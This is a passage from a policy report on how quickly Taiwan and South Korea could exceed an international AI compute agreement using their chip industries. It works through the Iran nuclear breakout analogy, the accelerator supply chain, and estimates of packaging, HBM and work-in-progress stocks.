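# AI breakout capacity of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as chip-producing states

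## What breakout capacity means and how an AI chip is made

In AI governance, breakout time is how long a state would need to build an AI system that an international agreement forbids, counted from the day it stops complying. Breakout capacity is the chips, factories, electricity, people and existing AI models that determine how short that time is. No such agreement is in force yet, but researchers have drafted several, and a common design caps the computation anyone may use to train an AI. A cap gives less protection if a determined state could exceed it quickly.

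Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have no developer at the AI frontier. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations in an AI system. South Korea makes most of the fast memory that sits beside those processors, and Japan supplies many of the materials and machines that both industries need. Even if chips are the scarce input to AI, whether these states are the best placed to break out depends on how much of breakout capacity a chip factory supplies.

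### The one-year margin in the Iran nuclear deal

The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The Congressional Research Service report *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses "breakout" to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its proportion of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons need about 90%. The time a state needs to break out therefore depends on its enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium it already holds.

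The 2015 deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, at 3.67% enrichment, and required it to cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,104. According to the Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to 12 months or more. One year had been the target from the start. In a background briefing that The Iran Primer published as *The Final Deal* (2015), an American official said that the President's minimum requirement was a one-year breakout time for ten years.

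The limit on uranium stocks mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching it to weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A state that holds 20% material has therefore done most of the enrichment work before a breakout begins. Iran had about 200 kilograms of it before an interim agreement in 2013, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further.

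That margin shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By June 2020 estimates of breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, and in March 2022 an American official gave a figure of as little as one week. The Congressional Research Service now describes the deal as effectively no longer in force. It also reports that American officials thought even a full return to the deal would have restored less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges in the meantime and would keep that experience even if inspectors removed the machines.

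The one-year figure covered only the time to produce the material. American intelligence thought that Iran would need about another year for the remaining steps to a weapon, though it could work on both at once. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared sites, but the American government thought it more likely to use secret ones. The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time measures "technical capacity and capability, not intent", so every country has a breakout timeline, including those with no interest in a bomb.

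### Setting a breakout time for AI

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one author proposed borrowing this design for a pause in AI development. The proposal defines the pause by a length of time, whereas other definitions set a maximum capability level or number of chips. Negotiators would choose a dangerous capability and estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach it from the best model the agreement allows. They would then set the allowed level low enough that this would take at least two to three years. The two capabilities the proposal counts as dangerous are fully autonomous AI self-improvement and the ability to attack people with biological weapons.

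The author argues for a margin of two to three years, compared with one year for Iran, because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. The aim is to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react. They would still have that time if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months. The author concedes that the one-year floor is somewhat arbitrary, and the two-to-three-year figure isn't based on a calculation either.

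The target is also hard to reconcile with the author's forecast that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at current rates. A freeze at today's frontier would miss the target, so the proposal accepts that developers would have to destroy the weights (the trained parameters) of their strongest models. Even that would set everyone back only to the level of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which the author puts six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A state without a frontier developer would therefore not have to start from nothing.

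Models and chips trade off against each other in this scheme. In one example, an agreement that permits a stronger model and some number of chips might leave the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. The factor of two is a guess, but the trade-off is sensible. Chip factories matter because a state that can add its own chips shortens the breakout time that negotiators thought they had secured.

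One reason uranium is an imperfect guide here is that enriched uranium does nothing to speed up further enrichment, whereas AI chips run models that help to build the next models and, increasingly, everything else that AI research needs. The last stretch is short in both cases, as the 90% figure shows. But enriching uranium takes a fixed amount of work, which a given set of centrifuges does at a fixed rate, while AI research speeds up on the same chips as the models improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this acceleration in a mathematical model of the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second. These are scenario assumptions that nobody has measured. If they are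 roughly right, permitting a slightly higher capability level reduces breakout time by far more than it seems to.

The other difference is that large stocks of AI chips already exist. Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium out of the country before it received sanctions relief, but millions of AI chips sit in data centres, nobody monitors them well, and factories add more every month. Gan calculates how this kind of growth would affect a pause between two rivals, assuming that the follower is six months behind the leader and computing capacity doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it catches up with the halted leader after 12 months. If both sides keep to the agreement for a year before the follower cheats, it needs 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years it needs only 5.74.

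In one variation of the model, the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader but is still six months behind, and its catch-up time at the start falls from 12 months to 4.4. This supports the idea that chips increase breakout capacity. However, the follower in the model already runs a research programme close to the frontier and draws 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. More chips would do less for a state that lacked such a programme.

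### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Each accelerator combines logic chips and stacks of memory in a single package. The United States leads in **design**, the first step. Nvidia's engineers lay out billions of transistors using software mostly from other American companies. Specialists then use the finished design files to make the masks that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

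Japan leads in making **wafers**, discs of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Companies such as Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO grow the silicon as one large crystal, slice it and polish the slices.

**Lithography** prints the pattern on the wafer. A machine projects the image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a chemical washes part of the coating away, and later steps cut the remaining pattern into the surface. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The September proposal puts its output at about 60 machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. ASML depends on the German company Carl Zeiss, which has no rival in the optics these machines need.

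A factory builds a **logic chip** in layers. For each layer, it lays down a film of material, prints a pattern on it, etches it and cleans the wafer. An advanced wafer typically takes three months or more to finish. It then holds a few dozen accelerator-sized logic chips, some of which will be faulty. Taiwan leads in making logic chips through TSMC, which manufactures other companies' designs.

A logic chip of this kind calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. **High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) supplies data faster. Manufacturers thin the memory chips, stack them eight or more high and run vertical connections through the stack, so that data travels a very short distance along more than a thousand parallel paths. South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, leads in HBM.

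**Advanced packaging** joins the logic chips and HBM stacks into an accelerator. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, they sit side by side on a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. Taiwan leads in this step too. A country with a large stock of logic chips but no HBM or packaging lines has no accelerators.

Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta also lead in making **servers**, which combine accelerators with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. The last step is the **data centre**, which houses thousands of servers, supplies them with electricity and connects them to one another at high speed. The United States leads in this step by a wide margin.

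No country covers the whole chain, though Taiwan comes closest, leading in three of the eight steps. This narrowness is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors follow the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Monitoring could begin at the fabrication plants, which is awkward for a chip-producing state because those plants are its greatest asset in a breakout.

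### Measuring computation, stock and flow

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. A newer accelerator may count as several. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and networking, which also affect the speed of a large run.

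An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or about 10^21 FLOP per chip per month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, according to MIRI's *Summary*. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the training limit in a month, while 16 would take about five years.

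Better algorithms get more out of the same computation, so FLOP are an incomplete measure. For that reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full paper behind the draft, proposes restricting some AI research as well as large training runs.

A state's stock is the number of accelerators already on its territory. Its flow is the number it can add each month. If a state starts with a stock *S*, adds a flow *f* every month and gets *r* FLOP a month from each accelerator, then after *t* months it has performed

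$$C = r\left(St + \tfrac{1}{2}ft^2\right)$$

operations. Take a run of 10^27 FLOP and some invented round numbers. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents and no way to get more would need ten months. A state that began with none, and added 100,000 a month, would need about four and a half. On paper, then, a large enough flow beats a respectable stock, and this is the intuition behind the whole idea that chip production gives a state breakout capacity. The formula assumes, generously, that every accelerator starts work as soon as it leaves the factory.

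### The claim as five premises

Whether chip production would allow a quick breakout is a question about capacity. It implies no intention on the part of Taiwan, South Korea or Japan to break an agreement or to leave one. For the answer to be yes, a chip-producing state must be able to do all of the following:

1. **Make complete accelerators.** It needs logic chips, HBM and packaging together, from its own plants or from suppliers that will still deliver after the breakout.
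2. **Keep them when foreign owners and suppliers object.** The chips on a production line usually belong to a foreign customer's order, and the line itself runs on foreign machines, parts and maintenance.
3. **Install and power them.** Accelerators in crates train nothing.
4. **Train a frontier model on them.** This takes researchers, data, software and experience of very large runs, and it corresponds to the weapon-building that Iran's one-year figure left out.
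5. **Finish before it is stopped.** Other states could respond with diplomacy, sanctions, a halt to supplies or, in the extreme case, force.

A state that failed the first test might still break out with imported accelerators it already had, but that breakout capacity would not come from its chip industry. Breakout capacity is also separate from denial power, which is a state's ability to slow others down by withholding something they need. A country can have a great deal of denial power without being able to build a frontier model. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over such concentrated supplies may give states structural power that does not come directly from military superiority.

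Construction time alone can delay a breakout. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Suppose the invented state above, which makes 100,000 accelerators a month, has no data centre for them at first. If one opens after four months, 400,000 accelerators start together and the run ends two months later, six months after the breakout began. If construction takes 12 months, the run ends just under 13 months after the breakout began. Beyond a certain rate of production, extra chips shorten the breakout by only weeks, and its length depends mainly on construction time. Existing sites could shorten the wait, since Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to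 let many data centres work effectively as one.

In Gan's model, other states can respond in time only if the delay before detection plus the delay before action is shorter than the breakout. Inspectors who need ten months to notice a violation would be quick enough if the breakout began on the first day of that pause, when catching up takes 12 months, but more than a month too late if it began a year later.

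## Taiwan: from logic chips to finished AI servers

Taiwan comes closer than South Korea or Japan to meeting the first premise, that a state can make complete accelerators. The main component its companies lack is memory. If Taiwan broke out, it could finish accelerators using the memory that had already arrived, but would then need more from abroad. The test is therefore how many accelerators it could finish with that stock.

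### TSMC's share of advanced logic

The Taipei research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry (contract chipmaking) market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Counterpoint Research puts the figure at 73%. These percentages cover chips of every age and price. TSMC has a larger share of the advanced capacity that accelerators need, for which Epoch AI uses a central estimate of 90% and a range of 85% to 95%.

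Manufacturers label each generation of chipmaking technology in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Leading accelerators use 3 nm or 5 nm logic chips. Nvidia's Blackwell processors are labelled 4 nm but belong to the 5 nm family. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm generation brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and the 5 nm generation 28%, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). The older 7 nm generation brought in 10%. The newest, 2 nm, brought in 8%, up from the 3% that Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports for the previous quarter.

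Advanced wafers cost more than older ones, so their share of TSMC's revenue overstates their share of its output. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one. Dividing TSMC's revenue from each generation by these prices gives about 400,000 wafers at 3 nm and 576,000 at 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025, or 325,000 a month in total. SemiAnalysis similarly estimates 385,000 wafers at 3 nm. By comparison, TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all generations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

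AI uses little of this. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, took about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reports shortages at both 3 nm and 2 nm, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. But a government that cared only about AI could switch Apple's production lines to AI accelerators and would then have far more logic chips than it could use. That reserve will shrink as AI chips, including Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, take a larger share of 3 nm production.

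Most of TSMC's advanced capacity is still in Taiwan. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says about 90% of the most advanced logic chips come from the island. The true figure is probably a little lower, since 90% is also the usual estimate for TSMC's total share, and the company now makes some of its advanced chips in Arizona. In May 2026, one of its six planned Arizona factories was running, making 4 nm chips.

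*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) cites a forecast by Taiwan's economics ministry that the island will still have about 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and close to 80% in 2036. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and argues that TSMC isn't leaving, so one would expect Tung to choose figures like these, but they fit TSMC's construction plans. Thirteen of the 20 factories that TSMC is building are in Taiwan, and it introduces each new generation there first. Tung doesn't expect 2 nm production in Arizona until around 2030.

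Taiwan's share of global capacity will fall faster, because other companies are building too. Tung cites a forecast by Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute that Taiwan will have 61% of capacity for chips at 6 nm and below in 2029. TrendForce expects it to have about 56% of advanced capacity in 2030. Even then, Taiwan would have many more logic chips than a breakout required.

### Packaging capacity

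CoWoS capacity is a better guide to the number of accelerators Taiwan can make. The same four designers used over 90% of it in 2025, so Taiwan could gain little by diverting capacity from other products. Analysts measure it in wafers per month, counting the wafers that supply the wiring layer, not the ones the logic chips are made on. TSMC cuts out the individual packages once the chips are in place.

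TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates for 2026 differ by more than 40%. Epoch AI expects between 90,000 and 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from about 70,000 at the end of 2025 and about 15,000 at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000. Taiwan's China Times gives more than 130,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026). The bank UBS estimates that ASE, another Taiwanese company, adds about 20,000 wafers of similar capacity, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*.

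Plans for 2027 are much larger. UBS expects TSMC to reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and the estimates in Tom's Hardware include a target of 227,000. This added capacity is not installed yet. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives delivery times of at least seven to nine months for packaging machines. Even if the government ordered more on the first day of a breakout, Taiwan would depend for the first half-year on the machines it already had and any that were about to arrive.

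Packaging seems even more concentrated in Taiwan than logic chip production. Some wafers made in Arizona are still sent to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The American company GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the wiring layers, which are only one part of the package, for TSMC in the United States, but it won't increase production until the first half of 2028. The estimates below treat all of TSMC's packaging as Taiwanese, which may slightly overstate Taiwan's output.

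### What the server makers add

Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron turn packaged accelerators into servers. They solder or clamp the accelerators onto circuit boards, add the other parts, fit the boards into a cabinet called a rack, connect the cables and coolant pipes, and test the result. In Nvidia's best-known current design, one rack holds 72 GPUs that work almost as a single machine. A million accelerators would fill nearly 14,000 of these racks.

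This assembly work matters for a breakout because it gives Taiwan many engineers who know how to turn accelerators into working systems, which few countries have. But Taiwanese companies also assemble servers abroad. Tung describes Foxconn, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec moving server production from the US-Mexico border region to Texas. In a breakout, plants in Taiwan would have to take over the assembly that normally happens in North America.

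Moving a server line is easier than moving chip production. It needs space, electricity for testing and a supply of fairly ordinary parts, but no lithography machines. The move would probably take weeks, although there is no good public estimate.

### If Taiwan kept every accelerator

Suppose that late in 2026 the Taiwanese government bans all accelerators from leaving the island. Suppose also that TSMC's engineers carry on as usual, the machines keep running, and the American companies that own most of the chips do nothing. These assumptions are far too favorable to Taiwan, but they give an upper limit on what its chip industry could contribute to a breakout.

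The accelerators would come from finished goods awaiting shipment, work in progress on the production lines, and new production that begins after the order. New production is the easiest to calculate. If *W* is the number of packaging wafers per month, *n* the number of accelerators that fit on each wafer, *y* the yield (the fraction that work) and *h* the number of H100-equivalents per accelerator, the monthly flow is

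$$F = W \times n \times y \times h$$

The low case sets *W* at 90,000 wafers, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and the high case sets it at 130,000, the China Times figure.

聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast from the research firm DIGITIMES that gives *n* and *y* together. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship worldwide in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million. It expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year. Dividing TSMC's accelerators by those wafers gives about ten accelerators per wafer. This figure already accounts for losses from faulty packages, because the forecast counts only accelerators that ship.

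Ten is approximate for 2026. Some of the wafers in the forecast will carry server processors instead of accelerators, and packages are getting larger, so more than ten may fit on a wafer today. However, smaller packages usually contain less computing capacity, so if *n* is too low, *h* will tend to be too high, and the two errors will partly cancel.

The value of *h* is an assumption, set at 2 in the low case and 3 in the high case. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a little over twice as fast as an H100 at the precision common in training. Rubin will be faster, while some of Google's and Amazon's chips are slower.

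| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers per month (*W*) | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| Working accelerators per wafer (*n* × *y*) | 10 | 10 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator (*h*) | 2 | 3 |
| Accelerators per month | 0.9 million | 1.3 million |
| **H100-equivalents per month (*F*)** | **1.8 million** | **3.9 million** |

This flow is 18 to 39 times the output of the invented state in the earlier example. In the low case, Taiwan takes about 25 minutes to package enough accelerators to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a month of running them.

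One month of Taiwanese production looks smaller next to the chips the rest of the world already has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A month of production equals 9% to 19% of that stock if the count is in H100-equivalents, but only 4% to 6% if it is in physical chips. The stock has grown since that count. Taiwan would need to keep its lines running for many months to match the computing capacity other countries have already installed.

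Work in progress is harder to estimate because the public figures are reported by company rather than by location. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator takes about eight weeks from the start of packaging to sale. If production is steady, eight weeks' worth of accelerators are between those two points at any time, which would be 1.7 million in the low case and 2.4 million in the high case.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a shorter period. In January 2026 the company held $8.8 billion of work in progress, valued at production cost. About three-quarters of Nvidia's inventory relates to GPUs, and Epoch AI thinks about 70% of the unfinished GPUs have entered packaging. That leaves roughly $4.6 billion of accelerators that already contain memory.

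How many weeks of production that represents depends on how quickly Nvidia uses components. The global HBM market was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounted for over 75% of consumption, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an accelerator's components. These figures imply that Nvidia used about $4.2 billion of components a month, so its work in progress amounted to about five weeks of production. The low case below uses five weeks and the high case eight.

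Longer test times could change this. According to Tom's Hardware, Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Slower testing would leave more accelerators on the line at any moment, but Taiwan would also have to wait longer to use them.

Finished goods are the most uncertain of all. Nvidia held another $8.8 billion of them in January, including products already outside Taiwan. These included about 700,000 H200s, which Nvidia probably intended to sell to Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports. An H200 is an H100 processor with more memory, so each would count as about one H100-equivalent. It isn't clear how many were in Taiwan, and Nvidia may have sold them since. The low case assumes Taiwan would find none.

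### Where production would stop

The monthly flow in the table is possible only if HBM keeps arriving. The only three companies that make it are South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Micron has memory plants in Taiwan, so the island might not lose all its supply at once. But Micron is under US jurisdiction, and its Taiwanese plants can't replace the supply from South Korea.

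Stocks of HBM are small. In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes that the GPU-related part of this is mostly HBM. Three-quarters of the total would be about $2.9 billion. On the same market figures as before, Nvidia was using about $2.8 billion of HBM a month, so it had roughly one month's supply, or slightly less after subtracting other materials. It is unknown how much of this supply was in Taiwan.

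A larger reserve of HBM is unlikely. Epoch AI describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Newer accelerators also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200, so a given stock of HBM completes about half as many B300s as H200s.

A government that planned a breakout in advance would try to stockpile HBM. At the prices and volumes of late 2025, three months' supply for all the world's accelerators would cost about $11 billion, which Taiwan could afford. Keeping the stockpile secret would be harder, because when every supplier is sold out, diverting memory to Taiwan would leave Nvidia or Google with less, and they would notice. An agreement that tracked HBM as well as finished accelerators would make the stockpile even harder to hide.

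Logic chips wouldn't run out first. An advanced wafer takes about three months to finish. This is broadly consistent with the 74 days of inventory TSMC held in the third quarter of 2025, according to an earnings call that Fintool published, though that measure mixes wafers of every generation with raw materials. Epoch AI then allows about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of a finished accelerator, which covers testing, cutting the wafer into chips, packaging, assembly and more testing.

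A logic wafer that TSMC started on the first day of a breakout would therefore take more than five months to become usable accelerators. Until then, every new accelerator would contain logic chips that were already in production when the breakout began. These would be plentiful, since the four American designers were using about 130,000 advanced wafers a quarter at the end of 2025, and each wafer yields dozens of chips. Most of them would pile up for lack of HBM. Diverting Apple's production lines to AI wouldn't help, because it would give Taiwan more logic chips half a year later but no more memory.

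Taiwan would also need networking parts to connect its servers into a training cluster. A large training run divides the work among thousands of accelerators, which exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves them idle much of the time. Nvidia designs the switches and network cards for its own systems. TSMC makes many of the chips inside them, but the optical parts that carry signals between racks come from suppliers in several countries. Epoch AI's estimates leave out networking, servers, power and cooling, so they don't show whether Taiwan has enough networking parts for a million extra accelerators.

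Software is only a limited obstacle, at least for designs already in mass production. An Nvidia GPU needs firmware, the built-in program that starts and controls it, and runs only versions digitally signed by Nvidia. But server makers must already have working copies, because they test complete systems before delivery. Anyone can download the software that researchers use to program these GPUs. Taiwan would lose Nvidia's help in fixing faults, and a new cluster of this size would have many. It would also lose new software versions, so a design that was still in testing on the first day might never work properly.

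Google's and Amazon's chips would be harder to use. Epoch AI notes that these companies build them for their own AI infrastructure, so few outsiders know how to run them at scale. In the DIGITIMES forecast, Broadcom and MediaTek, which help design chips for Google and others, account for about 18% of TSMC's CoWoS demand in 2027. A substantial minority of the accelerators Taiwan kept would probably be hard to combine with Nvidia's in a single training run.

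### What Taiwan could complete alone

If no more HBM arrived, Taiwan could finish the packages that already contained it and then use any HBM left in stock. The low case assumes no stock on the island, and the high case assumes one month's supply.

| H100-equivalents | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators awaiting shipment | 0 | 0.7 million |
| Work in progress that already has its memory | 2.1 million | 7.2 million |
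| New production from HBM in stock | 0 | 3.9 million |
| **Total** | **2.1 million** | **11.8 million** |
| Time until the last accelerator is finished | 5 weeks | about 3 months |

The high case is unlikely because it combines the largest estimate of every quantity and subtracts nothing for what server makers or customers have already moved abroad. Even the low case depends on some optimistic assumptions, including that Taiwan has enough boards, cables and cooling parts and that every accelerator on the line is a useful type.

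Taiwan therefore meets the first premise for one to three months. It couldn't sustain production beyond that, because the packaging lines would stop when the HBM ran out. But a breakout doesn't need sustained production if the chips already on the line are enough. If Taiwan could install and power all 2.1 million H100-equivalents in the low case, they could perform 10^27 operations in about two weeks. A tenth of them would take five months.

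On these numbers, Taiwan's advantage at the start of a breakout is mostly the stock on its production lines, and its size depends on when the breakout begins. That stock would be much smaller if an agreement had already cut chip production. But if South Korea continued to supply HBM, Taiwan could add another 1.8 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents every month until some other import ran short.

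## South Korea: memory, and how much of the rest of a chip it can make

South Korea has the memory that Taiwan would run out of, and its companies supply about four-fifths of the world's HBM. It has no logic chip that anyone uses to train frontier models, but Samsung could in principle make every main part of an accelerator, and two Korean start-ups already sell AI chips. Whether Korea meets the first premise depends on how far those chips are from one that could train a frontier model.

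### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A factory makes DRAM chips on a wafer, etches thousands of tiny holes into each chip and fills them with metal to form vertical connections. It then thins the chips and stacks them on a base chip, which passes data between the memory above it and the processor beside it.

HBM4 is the newest generation in mass production and usually has 12 layers of memory. SK Hynix's version has more than 20,000 vertical connections in a block 12.8 by 11 millimetres and less than a millimetre high, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK Hynix konzentriert sich auf Fertigung und Kühlung von HBM*. It exchanges data over 2,048 parallel paths, twice as many as the previous generation, HBM3E. Nvidia's Rubin can carry 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and AMD's MI455 432, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory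 v4 supply takes shape* (2026). Each stack holds 36 gigabytes, so a Rubin needs eight stacks, which contain 96 memory chips and eight base chips.

Manufacturers join the layers in two ways. Samsung and Micron use heat to press each chip onto the one below, leaving a thin film between them. This method works well even when chips are warped, as thin chips easily are, but the machine has to bond one layer at a time. SK Hynix melts the contacts together and then fills the gaps with a resin. That is faster and carries heat away better, but it is more sensitive to warping, and the resin has to reach every gap without leaving air pockets. This comparison comes from an SK Hynix presentation, so it may be biased toward the company's own method.

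Either way, small errors add up. If each layer goes on correctly with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability

$$Y = p^n$$

One bad layer in a 12-layer stack can waste the other eleven chips, even if they are good. With a yield of 99% per layer, 89% of 12-layer stacks work. At 97% per layer, only 69% of 12-layer stacks and 61% of 16-layer stacks do.

Real losses also include faulty memory chips and failures in final testing. 조 reports in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* that SK Hynix's HBM4 yield across all these stages recently reached the mid-60% range. SK Hynix says its yields are among the best in the industry. Raising yield from 60% to 65% gives 8.3% more memory from the same machines, which is very valuable when customers are asking SK Hynix for more than twice what it can supply.

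Even the three companies that make HBM have trouble with it. Samsung, the world's largest DRAM maker, repeatedly struggled to get earlier generations of HBM through Nvidia's tests. In 2026, SK Hynix's HBM4 had signal problems and qualified late. China's CXMT had 7% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share*, but that was mostly ordinary memory, and CXMT has yet to expand into HBM.

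### Three suppliers, two of them Korean

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based this on export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM, a rather indirect method, and others in the industry still expected SK Hynix to come first. *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* (조) reports that Counterpoint's research director expects Samsung to lead in 2027.

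Whether SK Hynix or Samsung leads in HBM hardly matters for a breakout, because both make it mostly in South Korea. Bernstein's figures for their HBM sales add up to $16.3 billion in one quarter. Once Micron's sales are included, the three-month HBM stockpile that would have cost Taiwan about $11 billion in late 2025 would now cost closer to $20 billion.

Nobody could quickly replace the Korean supply. Micron had shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4 by June 2026 and wants to raise its share of the HBM market to 20–29%. But 김 points out in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* that Micron's capacity is far behind its rivals'. Micron expects its new plant at Tongluo in Taiwan to ship products in mid-2027, and the industry's next large memory factories don't open until 2028.

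South Korea could probably make more HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix earned about $128 billion in DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Bernstein estimates that HBM was only about 13% of that, although high prices for ordinary memory mean this figure understates HBM's share of physical output. SK Hynix moved some HBM4 capacity to ordinary DRAM when qualification slipped, so the wafer lines can switch between the two. Stacking and testing machines would limit how much capacity could move from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

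More memory wouldn't help, though, without more logic chips and packages to go with it. If a country can make *L* working logic chips, *M* stacks of memory and *P* packages a month, and each accelerator needs *a* logic chips and *b* stacks, its output is

$$A = \min\left(\frac{L}{a}, \frac{M}{b}, P\right)$$

In a breakout, Taiwan would have plenty of logic chips (*L*) and packaging (*P*) but would soon have no memory (*M*). South Korea has so much memory that doubling it would add no accelerators. Its accelerator output depends on how many suitable logic chips and packages it can make without Taiwan.

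### The base chip under the stack

Even South Korea's memory contains some foreign-made parts. SK Hynix made its own base chips up to HBM3E, but HBM4 base chips need more complex logic, which memory factories aren't well suited to making. SK Hynix therefore buys them from TSMC, which makes them on a 12 nm process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Nvidia-qualified chip marks pivotal step in Samsung’s push* gives 14 nm. Either process is several generations behind TSMC's newest.

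| | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | Maker of the HBM4 base chip | Reported plans for later base chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | TSMC, 12 nm class | TSMC, 3 nm, with Intel a possible extra supplier |
| Samsung | 33% | Samsung, 4 nm | Samsung, 4 nm and later 2 nm; TSMC for some custom memory |
| Micron | 18% | Micron, on a DRAM process | TSMC |

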